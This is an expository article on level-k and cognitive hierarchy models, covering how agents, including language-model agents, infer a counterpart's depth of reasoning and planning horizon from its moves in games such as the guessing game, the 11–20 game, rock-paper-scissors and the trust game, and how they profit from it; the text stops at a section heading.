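# How AI agents model and exploit the limited reasoning of their counterparts

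## Levels of reasoning and what counts as exploitation

When two parties negotiate, trade or play a game, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Each therefore has to predict the other's move, which depends on what the other predicts in turn, and so on. In principle this reasoning never ends, but in practice people stop after a step or two, and many computer programs also stop early. An agent that can tell where its counterpart stops can often profit from it.

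AI researchers call the general skill opponent modelling. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) describe a model of another agent as a function that takes in the history of an interaction and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action or its goal. Games such as chess motivated much of the early work. Programs for these games normally planned against a flawless opponent, and researchers saw that a program could do better against a real player if it had a model of that player's limits. Meanwhile, economists found an exact way to describe one such limit by counting the steps of reasoning a player makes about the other players.

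### The guessing game

Much of the economists' work uses a simple contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and a fixed prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to average 50 should guess about 33.3. That guess is a best response, the action that pays most given what one expects the other side to do. (Strictly, the best guess is slightly lower, because one's own number pulls the average down, but in a group of fifteen the difference is small.)

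A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The guessing game has only one, in which everybody guesses 0. No average can exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either, and repeating this reasoning lowers the limit towards 0. The argument requires every player to be rational, to believe that the others are rational, to believe that the others believe this too, and so on without end.

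In the level-k model, the chain of reasoning can stop after a finite number of steps. A level-0 player does not think about the others and picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 and guesses 33.3, and a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 and guesses 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which reaches 0 only at infinite depth.

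One feature of this model is odd. A level-3 player thinks that everyone else is level-2, so the deeper a player reasons, the less its picture of the room resembles the room. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a level-k player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They reasoned that each further step takes more working memory, so that fewer and fewer people take it, and they captured this with a Poisson distribution. The share of players at level k is

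f(k) = τ^k · e^(−τ) / k!

where τ is the average number of steps in the population. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below but overlooks everyone at its own level or above. It therefore believes that the share of level-h players, for any h below k, is

g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1))

If τ = 1.5, f(0) is about 0.223 and f(1) about 0.335. A level-2 player assumes that all the other players are level-0 or level-1, so it divides each share by their sum, 0.558, to get 40% level-0 and 60% level-1. It expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7.

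| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The guesses in the last column bunch together. The average guess in this population is about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22, and even a player of unlimited depth who knew the population would guess that number. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the two models as ends of one scale, with a single parameter that sets how much weight a player gives to levels further below its own.

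Quantal response instead relaxes the assumption that players always take the best action. A player chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(λU(a)), where U(a) is the payoff the player expects from a and λ is the precision of the choice. At λ = 0 the choice is purely random, and as λ approaches infinity the player always takes the best action. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) explains that level-k models keep best response and drop the requirement that beliefs about others be correct, while quantal response equilibrium does the reverse.

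### How many steps people take

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) tested the two-thirds game on 67 people in four sessions. The average first guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33.3 or 22.2, and no more than a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. Two thirds of the average was about 25, so a player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost to someone who stopped at level 2 and guessed 22.2.

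Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each. By the last round, the median guess had dropped from around 30 to 10 or less. The players seem to have kept taking the same two steps of reasoning from a lower starting point, because the most common choice was still about two steps down when counted from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Nagel found no support for the idea that they had learned to think further ahead about one another.

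Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 samples of the guessing game and got a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Company chief executives came out at 1.0, portfolio managers at 2.8 and game theorists at 3.7. Across 60 games of other kinds the median was 1.55, and half the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21, so 1.5 is a fair first guess about strangers. It is a poor guess about any particular stranger, and the number also moves with the setting. In one version of the guessing game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person per round roughly doubled the estimate. In another, where players had to aim above the average and the equilibrium lay at the top of the range, it fell to nearly 0. (Size plays a similar part among small language models: *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports deeper guesses from larger ones.)

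A single guess of 22 could come from two steps of reasoning or from a hunch, so it is hard to infer a player's depth of reasoning from one action. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) avoided much of this problem by having 88 students each play 16 different two-player guessing games, with new ranges and multipliers each time and no feedback. Each level of reasoning implies its own sequence of 16 guesses, and a player would be very unlikely to match one by chance because every game allowed at least 200 whole-number guesses. In seven or more of the games, 43 of the students matched one sequence to within half a point. Twenty of them were level-1, twelve level-2 and three level-3, and eight played the equilibrium.

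A level-2 player computes correctly and wants to win, and its only mistake is in its beliefs about the other player. Costa-Gomes and Crawford could therefore attribute the departure from equilibrium among the 35 students who matched a level to wrong beliefs rather than confusion or generosity. The other 45 students didn't fit any type as cleanly, and some of them may well have been confused.

All of this concerns first encounters. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) conclude in their survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, that people's initial responses to a game often depart systematically from equilibrium, and that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict those responses better than equilibrium does.

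### Depth is not foresight

Depth of reasoning is different from planning horizon, which is the number of future moves or rounds a player takes into account. A chess player who looks five moves ahead but assumes the opponent moves at random has a fairly long horizon but a depth of one. A single round of the guessing game has no future moves to plan for, but players can still reason at any depth.

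Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, come closest to separating the two in an experiment. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another. A single round of this game can't be used to measure depth, because every player from level-1 upwards defects. So Gill and Rosokha had 394 students choose a plan for the whole game from a menu of ten, such as "always defect" or "tit for tat", and say how many of the others they expected to choose each plan. A level-0 player picks a plan at random, a level-1 player best-responds to ten equally likely plans, and a level-2 player best-responds to the plans a level-1 player might choose.

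In the first game, 14.7% of the students fitted only level 1 and 20.1% fitted only level 2. By the twenty-fifth game, the figures were 7.6% and 32.7%. Every plan on the menu covered every round, so the shift reflects what the students expected of one another rather than how many rounds they planned for. The classification is rough, because a third of the students fitted both levels at first and a quarter still did at the end, and Gill and Rosokha did not test for levels above 2.

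### What counts as exploitation

Comparing payoffs doesn't always reveal exploitation, because the better reasoner can earn less than its opponent. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, gives an example. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each loses 8. If both choose B, each gains 1. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose one player is naive and tosses a coin, while the other knows this and plays the best response, which is B. The naive player then averages 3 and the better reasoner only 0.5.

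A sounder test compares the outcome with what would have happened if the counterpart had reasoned more deeply, keeping the rules, the information and each side's alternatives the same. An agent exploits a counterpart when the counterpart earns less than it would have in that case and the agent earns more than it could have. By this test, the better reasoner exploited the coin-tosser. If the coin-tosser had expected the better reasoner to choose B, it would have chosen A and earned 5, leaving the better reasoner with 0. The better reasoner gained half a point from the coin-tosser's naivety, even though it finished well behind.

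Whether the coin-tosser was exploited depends on how much more deeply we assume it could have reasoned. If the benchmark is the equilibrium in which both players randomise, each would have earned 2/3, so the coin-tosser's 3 makes its naivety look like an advantage. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, equilibrium provides a natural benchmark, the amount a player can guarantee itself. In other games, a claim of exploitation means little unless it specifies what the deeper-reasoning counterpart would have done.

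Holding everything else fixed also excludes advantages unrelated to depth of reasoning. Suppose a seller would accept 60 for a machine and a buyer would pay up to 100, so a deal creates a surplus of 40. If the seller has another offer at 90, the buyer will have to pay at least 90 however well it reasons. Patience is another such advantage. In the standard model of bargaining by alternating offers, both sides reason without limit, and the more patient one still gets more. If a party that discounts each round of delay by 10% makes the first offer to one that discounts it by 20%, the more patient party takes about 71% of the surplus.

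The effect of better information is harder to separate from that of deeper reasoning, because a deep reasoner considers what it can infer from the other side's willingness to deal. Camerer and colleagues analyse a betting experiment with four equally likely states, A to D. When the state is A or B, Player I learns only that it is one of those two. If both players agree to bet, Player I wins 32 from Player II in state A and loses 28 in state B. But Player II can tell when the state is A, and then refuses to bet, so Player I can only lose by accepting. A level-1 Player I overlooks this, sees even odds of winning 32 or losing 28, and accepts. In the experiment, 77% of players in this position accepted.

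In state B, Player II knows only that the state is "B or C", and 83% of people in that position bet. As a result, a Player I who bets knowing only that the state is "A or B" loses about 12 on average. One more step of reasoning would have led Player I to decline the bet and lose nothing, so Player I's shallow reasoning caused the loss that Player II's information made possible.

Player II, however, may have accepted the bet without modelling its counterpart. Accepting wins it 28 in state B and loses it 20 in state C, so the bet is worth taking against a partner who bets at random. A player can therefore profit from a counterpart's limited reasoning without noticing it. Similarly, a stronger AI negotiator that gets better terms may or may not have done so by modelling the other agent.

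### Why equilibrium is safe and what it costs

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can protect itself from exploitation by playing an equilibrium strategy. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) defines a strategy as safe if its average payoff against any opponent is at least the value of the game, which is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee. In these games, the safe strategies and the equilibrium strategies are the same.

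Rock-paper-scissors shows the risk of exploiting an opponent. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the equilibrium strategy of playing each move a third of the time averages exactly 0 against anyone, including someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly. Always playing paper would average 0.25 a round against that person, but it gives up the guarantee of averaging 0, and an opponent who catches on will switch to scissors and win every round. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a dilemma: equilibrium play is too conservative against a limited opponent, while a best response to an estimated model of that opponent is vulnerable to errors in the estimate.

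Outside two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium play is no longer even guaranteed to be safe. Ganzfried's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses 1, and a crash costs each of them 10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. Against someone who never swerves, a driver using this equilibrium strategy loses 1.9 on average, while a driver who always swerves loses 1.

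Camerer and colleagues calculated how much more players in five sets of experiments would have earned by best-responding to a theory's forecast of other people's choices. They expressed this improvement over the subjects' actual earnings as a share of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of everyone's choices. Forecasts from the cognitive hierarchy model, with τ estimated from the other four sets, captured between 17% and 71% of the possible gain, and outperformed equilibrium forecasts in all five sets. Equilibrium forecasts captured at most 39%, and in one set following them would have earned less than the subjects actually did. These are gains to the forecaster, though, and in games that are not zero-sum, some of them need not come at anyone else's expense.

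## Inferring depth of reasoning from a counterpart's moves

Population averages give an agent a first guess about how deeply a stranger reasons. To exploit a particular counterpart, the agent has to infer that counterpart's level of reasoning from its moves. The standard method is Bayes' rule, in which the agent starts with a belief about how likely each level is, checks how well each level predicts the latest move, and shifts its belief towards the levels that predicted it well.

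Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, adapted an older experiment, the 11–20 game, to suit this kind of inference. Two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70. Each earns the number they picked, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's number, or plus 8 if it is exactly 1 below. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 70. A level-1 player expects 70 and picks 68, hoping to earn 92. A level-2 player picks 66, a level-3 player picks 64, and each further level goes 2 lower.

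### Three moves, step by step

Suppose the agent considers only levels 0 to 3. It can take its starting belief, or prior, from the cognitive hierarchy model. With τ = 1.5, the model gives 24% for level 0, 36% for level 1, 27% for level 2 and 13% for level 3, after scaling the shares to add to 100%.

The agent also needs a rule for mistakes, since real players don't follow any level perfectly. In CHBench, Liu and colleagues assume that a player above level 0 takes its level's best action with a fixed probability and otherwise picks at random among the remaining actions. Suppose every player here, including level 0, picks its level's number 60% of the time and each of the other 20 numbers 2% of the time.

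Now the opponent plays 66. The agent multiplies its belief in each level by the probability of seeing 66 from that level. This gives 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.162 for level 2 and 0.36 × 0.02 = 0.0072 for level 1. Levels 0 and 3 together add 0.0074, so the total is about 0.177. Dividing 0.162 by that total gives a new belief in level 2 of 92%. The opponent then plays 68 twice, and the agent repeats the calculation after each move, using its latest beliefs as the prior.

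| Moves seen | Level 0 (plays 70) | Level 1 (plays 68) | Level 2 (plays 66) | Level 3 (plays 64) | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 36% | 27% | 13% | 68 |
| 66 | 3% | 4% | 92% | 1% | 64 |
| 66, 68 | 1% | 56% | 42% | 1% | 66 |
| 66, 68, 68 | under 1% | 97% | 2% | under 1% | 66 |

After the first move, the agent is confident in an estimate that is probably wrong. By the third move, the opening 66 looks like a slip by a level-1 player. The agent could revise its estimate only because it allowed for slips. With an error rate of zero, the opening 66 would have permanently ruled out level 1, and the 68 that followed would have fitted no remaining level.

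The best reply is usually one level above the counterpart's most likely level, but the first row is an exception. Level 1 is the most likely level there, and the best reply to it is 66. However, 68 earns slightly more on average (72.0 against 71.6) because it loses fewer points if the counterpart is not at level 1. An agent does better by weighing every level by its probability than by assuming the most likely one is correct.

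A single move reveals less about a player's level when the player's choices are noisier. Zhang and Sarkar generated their simulated opponents' past moves with quantal response, using payoffs against the level below, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At a precision of λ = 10, a level-1 player picks its best response, 68, about 96% of the time. This falls to 30% at λ = 3 and just under 10% at λ = 1, about twice the rate of random choice. Language models given 30 such moves inferred the opponent's level well only at λ = 10, and only in some games. Gill and Rosokha allow for errors in players' beliefs as well as their choices, and their level-2 player knows that level-1 players sometimes make mistakes.

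### What a wrong estimate costs

The best reply to a level-1 opponent who plays 68 is 66, which earns 90. An agent that overestimates the opponent by one level plays 64 and earns 64, while one that underestimates by one level plays 68 and earns 68. Both earn less than the 70 they would get by picking 70 without any reasoning.

The risk grows with the opponent's depth. To undercut a level-k opponent, the agent has to play 68 − 2k, which gives up 2k + 2 points compared with the safe 70 in return for a chance at the 24-point bonus. Leaving aside the smaller bonus, the gamble pays only if the probability that the opponent plays exactly the predicted number is above

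(k + 1) / 12

That is about 17% for a level-1 opponent, 50% for level 5 and 83% for level 9. An agent therefore needs much stronger evidence to profit from a deep reasoner than from a shallow one.

An agent that correctly estimates its opponent's depth of reasoning exploits that opponent, even though the opponent doesn't pay the bonus. If the level-1 player had reasoned two steps further and answered the agent's 66 with 64, it would have earned 88 instead of 68, and the agent would have earned only 66.

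When two agents want to coordinate, both can suffer if one misjudges the other's depth of reasoning. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied agents built on language models in a repeated matrix game, two navigation tasks and a cooking game. Agents with mismatched depths reasoned too little or too much about each other and coordinated worse. The paper's remedy was an agent that estimates its partner's depth from past play and uses the estimate to predict the partner's next action. An agent can use the same estimate to help a partner or to exploit an opponent.

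### When the moves cannot reveal the level

All of this assumes that different levels make different moves. Zhang and Sarkar turn that assumption into a formal condition. Let a(0) be the level-0 action, and let a(k) be the best response to a(k−1). A game is level-K distinguishable if

a(j) ≠ a(k) for every pair of levels 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

In words, no two levels up to K choose the same action.

The condition fails even in a simple negotiation. Two players have to divide five books and three hats, and each values every item. Both name the bundle they want at the same time, and if the claims overlap, neither gets anything. Suppose a level-0 player asks for four books and one hat. The best response is to claim everything left over, so a level-1 player asks for one book and two hats. A level-2 player expects that claim and asks for the rest, which is four books and one hat again. Level 2 therefore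 makes the same claim as level 0, level 3 makes the same claim as level 1, and the pattern repeats at every higher level.

Observing more moves won't help the agent tell level 0 from level 2 here. Any given move is as likely from one as from the other, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. If the agent starts out giving level 2 a 27% chance and level 0 a 24% chance, it will still hold those odds after a thousand moves. This does no harm within the game, because the best reply to both levels is the same, but it does harm if the agent carries its estimate into another game where the two levels behave differently. Zhang and Sarkar derived this result for a one-shot simplification of a negotiation that other researchers had used to test language models. In a real negotiation, later offers might let the agent tell the levels apart.

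In other bargaining games, more levels of reasoning produce distinct moves. In one that Zhang and Sarkar adapted, two players each demand between 1 and 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands fit within the prize, both players get what they asked for. If not, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A greedy level-0 player demands 20, and each higher level demands 1 less than the level below, until level 9 demands 11. Undercutting 11 would earn 80% of 10, or 8, whereas settling for the remaining 9 earns 9. Level 10 therefore demands 9, and level 11 demands 11, which makes it indistinguishable from level 9.

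In any game with a finite set of actions, players at different levels of reasoning must eventually choose the same action. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-10 player chooses 50, the lowest number allowed. Nobody can undercut that, so a level-11 player goes back to 70 and looks like a level-0 player.

Even a distinct move doesn't prove that a player reasoned through each level. Someone who notices that each level subtracts 2 can jump straight to 58, the level-6 number, without considering what anyone expects. To catch this, Zhang and Sarkar also built a five-player game in which the numbers for successive levels run 20, 17, 14, 11 and then jump to 18. A player who just keeps subtracting 3 goes wrong at the fourth level.

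### The unknown starting point

The level inferred from a player's move depends on what level-0 players do, which an observer usually has to assume. If level-0 players in the modified 11–20 game pick at random instead of choosing 70, the best response to them is 70, because 68 earns only about 69.5 on average. Level 1 then plays 70 and level 2 plays 68, so the level assigned to each choice rises by one. A choice of 68 therefore indicates two steps of reasoning if level-0 players pick at random, but only one if they choose 70.

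The reply to a player who keeps choosing 68 is still 66, however the agent labels that player. As with the item division, a wrong label leads to mistakes when the agent uses it to predict behaviour elsewhere. Zhang and Sarkar use both definitions of level 0. When they describe the opponent in words, a level-0 player picks the top number, but when they supply past moves, it picks numbers at random. They warn that results against level-0 opponents are not comparable between the two set-ups.

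Researchers disagree about the original 11–20 game in the same way. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes one account in which level-0 players choose the highest or most obvious number, and another, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which they choose at random. *S Equilibrium* (2023) notes that level-0 play may depend on the features of the game when some choices stand out more than others. It also objects to building a whole chain of best responses on one assumed belief, since a small change in that belief can alter every response in the chain.

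One response is to try different level-0 rules until the model fits. *Going... going... wrong* (2021) tested level-k models on auction bids. The standard version, which assumes that level-0 bidders bid either what the item is worth to them or at random, predicted the bids badly. Switching to a cognitive hierarchy model made almost no difference. Another level-0 rule might have fit the bids, but the paper argues that unless researchers restrict the possible rules, the model makes no definite predictions and researchers can't distinguish it from its rivals.

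Level-0 players who move at random are also hard to distinguish from careless players of any other level. Earlier studies estimated their share of the population at between 0% and 42%. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) estimates 18% using a level-k model, but notes that the model can't separate random play by level-0 players from random errors by everyone else. It also suggests that a high estimate may indicate that the model is wrong. An agent that classifies an erratic counterpart as level-0 may be facing a deeper reasoner who often makes mistakes.

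### Tracking beliefs round by round

Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, chose their level-0 rule by testing several candidates against data from participants playing repeated rock-paper-scissors. Under the best-fitting rule, people expect a level-0 player to repeat the moves it has recently used most often. The researchers used this rule to build CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), a model of a player that revises its estimate of the opponent's level after every round.

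CHASE gives each of a player's moves a score, called an attraction, and updates it after each round:

new A = old A + α × (I − old A)

Here I is 1 for the move the player just made and 0 for the others, and α sets how quickly the influence of old moves fades. With α = 0.3, a move with an attraction of 0.5 rises to 0.65 if the player uses it and falls to 0.35 if not. A level-0 player favours the move with the highest attraction, and a player at each higher level chooses a noisy best response to the level below.

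Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors have lately favoured rock. A level-0 opponent will probably play rock again. A level-1 opponent expects the agent to play rock and answers with paper. A level-2 opponent expects the agent to play paper and answers with scissors. Each level leads to a different move, so the opponent's move is evidence of its level. If the agent had favoured scissors instead, a level-1 opponent would play rock, just like a level-0 opponent, and the agent couldn't tell them apart from that round. Since habits shift during a match, several rounds together can distinguish levels that look identical in a single round.

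After each round, the player works out how likely the opponent's move was at each level below the player's own maximum, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. People differ in how much a single move changes their beliefs, so CHASE uses a parameter γ and replaces each probability L with a weight proportional to e^(γL) before the update. Suppose the move had a probability of 0.7 at level 0, 0.2 at level 1 and 0.1 at level 2, and the player began with equal beliefs. Plain Bayesian updating would put 70% on level 0, while CHASE would put 46% on it with γ = 1 and 88% with γ = 5. The player then averages the predictions of all the levels, weighted by these beliefs, and noisily best-responds to the result.

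CHASE fitted the choices of 553 participants better than rival models across nine sub-studies with different versions of the game. Some participants faced computer opponents that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. Their scores beat chance against all three but fell as the opponent's level rose, and about 78% identified their opponents' levels correctly. Buergi and colleagues built these opponents from a simplified version of CHASE, which makes this test favourable to the model, but CHASE also fitted matches between people best.

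Even with a good model, the evidence often stays ambiguous. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, fitted CHASE to people and to language models, including GPT-5, which scored higher than the people. In 45.4% of the trials, the player's estimated belief gave no single level a probability above one half. An agent that waited for one level to pass that threshold would have had nothing to act on in those trials.

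### Estimating an opponent's level during a chase

In a game with movement, each step can be evidence of how deeply a player reasons. In *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Guan, Maity and colleagues (2020) simulated a pursuer trying to catch an evader on an 18-by-18 grid with obstacles, random wind and two exits. A level-0 vehicle moves at random but avoids immediate crashes, and each higher level computes its best plan against the level below.

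For each candidate level of reasoning, the agent calculates how probable each step of its counterpart's path so far would have been, given the wind. It multiplies these probabilities and picks the level with the highest product, which is also the most probable level under Bayes' rule if all levels start out equally likely. It then plays one level above that estimate, up to its own maximum. All the vehicles plan to the end of the game, so one that looked only a few moves ahead could easily be mistaken for a shallow reasoner.

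Against a level-2 evader, a level-2 pursuer won 47.6% of 1,500 simulated games and a level-3 pursuer won 51.7%. In one game with the roles reversed, a level-3 evader headed for the right-hand exit, drew a level-2 pursuer after it, and then escaped through the left-hand one. The detour was the best response to how a level-2 pursuer behaves, so the evader needed no special rule for deception.

Overestimating the opponent had almost no effect on the results here. A level-4 pursuer won 50.9% of its games against the level-2 evader, and the gap between that and 51.7% is small enough to be chance. Plans at high levels are so similar that the agent had trouble telling a level-3 evader from a level-4 one, but the confusion hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues found a similar convergence in matrix games, where levels 3 and 4 predicted nearly identical play by language models. In the modified 11–20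 game, by contrast, levels are easy to tell apart, but confusing them hurts the agent's results much more. Confusion is dangerous when a counterpart's early moves fit two levels but its later moves fit only one.

### Counterparts that change level

As used in the worked example, Bayes' rule ignores the order of the moves. The sequence 68, 68, 66 leads to the same 97% belief in level 1 as 66, 68, 68. Ignoring the order is right if the opponent has a fixed level and slipped once. If the opponent has just started to reason one step deeper, the agent will keep playing 66 when it should play 64, and earn 66 instead of 88.

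To track a counterpart whose depth of reasoning changes, Guan and colleagues have the agent consider only a moving window of recent steps. With a short window, the agent detects a change quickly but has less evidence, so it also reacts to more slips. Tracking is harder when both sides adapt, because each assumes that the other's level is constant while changing its own in response. In a simulated chase where both sides adapted, their levels swung widely before settling.

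Some counterparts do not adapt in this way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* distinguishes a static level, which a player chooses once and keeps for the whole game, from a dynamic level, which the player revises during play. A static player is easier to exploit because every move adds evidence about its level, and that evidence stays valid.

A player can also seem to change level when only its starting point has moved. This happened in Nagel's guessing game, where people counted two steps of reasoning from the previous round's average. If that average was 22, two steps lead to a guess of about 10. An observer who still counted from 50 would see four steps, conclude that the player had learned to think more deeply, and expect another guess of about 10 in the next round. The player would instead go lower, to about two steps below the latest average.

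## Inferring how far ahead a counterpart plans

When two players meet repeatedly, an agent needs to know how many future rounds its counterpart considers, as well as how deeply the counterpart reasons. The agent can't infer depth by analyzing the repeated prisoner's dilemma one round at a time, because every level above 0 defects, so it has to consider plans that cover several rounds. In one version that Gill and Rosokha used, each player earns 48 in a round if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12.

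Looking ahead can make cooperation the better choice. If each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, a game lasts four rounds on average. Against a partner that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good, cooperating throughout earns an average of 4 × 48 = 192, while defecting throughout earns an average of 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. A player who defects against this partner may be thinking only about the current round, or it may have planned for the whole game but wrongly expected the partner to defect. In other games, a player may plan ahead well but not care what happens to its partner.

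### When a short horizon looks like selfishness

To compare a short-sighted player with an uncaring one, an agent needs a measure of how much a player cares. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018), in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, use this one:

utility = own payoff − α × max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0)

The parameter α measures guilt about earning more than the partner. A selfish player has α = 0, and a player with α = 1 gets no benefit from being ahead.

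Now suppose two companies share a machine. Each month the counterpart uses it first and its partner uses it second, and each earns 10 from its turn. The counterpart can pay 2 to service the machine. If it skips the service, the machine will break down next month after the counterpart's turn, and the partner will earn nothing that month.

A fair company (α = 1) that considers only the current month compares 10 for skipping with 8 for servicing, so it skips. A selfish company (α = 0) that considers both months compares 10 + 10 = 20 for skipping with 8 + 10 = 18 for servicing, so it also skips. The fair company would have serviced the machine if it had considered the next month too, because skipping would have been worth 10 + (10 − 10) = 10 to it, and servicing 18.

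Watching the same decision many times wouldn't help, even if both companies sometimes made mistakes. Skipping is worth exactly 2 more than servicing to each of them, so under quantal response with the same precision they would make mistakes equally often, and updating by Bayes' rule would never change the odds between them.

The agent has to see a different decision. If the companies swap turns, a breakdown next month will cost the counterpart its own 10. The selfish planner then services the machine (18, against 10 for skipping), while the fair but short-sighted company still skips (10, against 8 for servicing). If the machine is instead about to break down this month, during the partner's turn, the fair but short-sighted company services it, because skipping is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to it, while the selfish planner skips.

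| Counterpart | Partner would lose next month | Counterpart would lose next month | Partner would lose this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, plans both months | Services | Services | Services |
| Fair, plans this month only | Skips | Skips | Services |
| Selfish, plans both months | Skips | Services | Skips |
| Selfish, plans this month only | Skips | Skips | Skips |

The distinction matters because a reminder about next month might change the fair company's mind, whereas the selfish planner already knows about the breakdown and would want to be paid for the service.

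Some tasks reveal a player's planning horizon, or how many steps ahead they look, much better than others. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each of several tasks could be expected to reduce an observer's uncertainty. Their simulated players looked one, two or three steps ahead in a branching tree, paying to uncover the rewards along it before choosing a path. In a tree two levels deep, all three kinds of player behaved alike, and the observer identified the right horizon a third of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 60% with three levels and 72% with six.

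### Horizon and depth in the trust game

Hula and colleagues set out to jointly estimate a player's guilt, planning horizon and depth of mentalising from the player's moves in a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return.

If the investor sends everything, the trustee holds 60. Each unit returned costs the trustee 1 and narrows the gap between the players by 2, so in the last round returning money is worthwhile only if α is above 0.5. A generous return in the last round is therefore evidence of guilt. A generous return earlier in the game is much weaker evidence, because a selfish trustee who plans ahead will also return money to keep the investments coming, and so can look fair.

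Depth of mentalising is the number of nested models of other minds that a player holds, on a scale where −1 means that it models nobody. A level-0 player tries to work out how guilty its partner is, and a level-1 player also considers what its partner is concluding about it. Each player in the model assumes that its partner is one level below it and plans equally far ahead. The possible planning horizons are 0, 2 and 7 rounds beyond the current one, where 2 stands for anything from 1 to 3 and 7 for anything from 4 to 9.

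Working out the best move exactly is impractical at the longest horizon. Even when each player can choose only five amounts, a round has 21 possible outcomes, and eight rounds can unfold in almost 38 billion ways. Hula and colleagues therefore adapted a Monte Carlo planner, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all:

1. Draw a level of guilt for the partner from the player's current beliefs.
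2. Play the game forward against that imagined partner, favouring moves that scored well in earlier simulations but giving rarely tried moves a chance.
3. On reaching a situation that no earlier simulation has visited, continue with a rule of thumb until the planning horizon.
4. Add the total utility to the running average for each move made along the way.

With 25,000 simulations, the averages were fairly stable even for a player looking nine rounds ahead, and the calculation took about two minutes. The player then chooses by quantal response. To estimate a real player's guilt, horizon and depth, Hula and colleagues ran the planner for every combination of the three and picked the one that made the observed moves most probable.

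They checked the method on 2,025 simulated games in which they knew the right answers. It recovered guilt very reliably and slightly overestimated the trustees' depth. Its worst error was often inferring a horizon of 2 for an investor with a horizon of 7 when the trustee's horizon was 2. A short-sighted trustee takes the money too early for a patient investor to gain from its patience, so patient and short-sighted investors make similar choices. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) states more generally that planning further ahead can change a player's first move only if the player expects different moves to draw different responses.

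A counterpart's planning horizon can be hard to infer separately from its depth of reasoning. A level-0 trustee assumes that the investor learns nothing from how much the trustee returns, so it has no reason to look ahead, and its moves can't reveal how far ahead it can plan. A short horizon can also hide depth. In one simulated pairing, a level-1 trustee with a horizon of 7 fooled a level-2 investor with a horizon of 2 for almost the whole game. The investor reasoned deeply enough to understand the deception, but an observer could easily have mistaken it for a shallow reasoner.

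Hula and colleagues then applied the method to 195 pairs of real players. The fitted model gave each observed move a probability of about 31% on average, compared with 20% for a random guess among five options, which still leaves a lot unexplained. Estimated horizons were shorter for investors who faced trustees with borderline personality disorder, or trustees of lower socio-economic status, than for those who faced an anonymous comparison group. Hula and colleagues suggest that these trustees disrupted their partners' planning. The simulations show that the investors might instead have still planned far ahead but had nothing to gain from it.

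This method suits a researcher analysing a finished game better than an agent in the middle of one. The players in the model infer only each other's guilt. Hula and colleagues say that letting them also infer each other's horizon or depth would make the computation radically harder, and they recommend looking for a simpler game.

### Computation as a hidden budget

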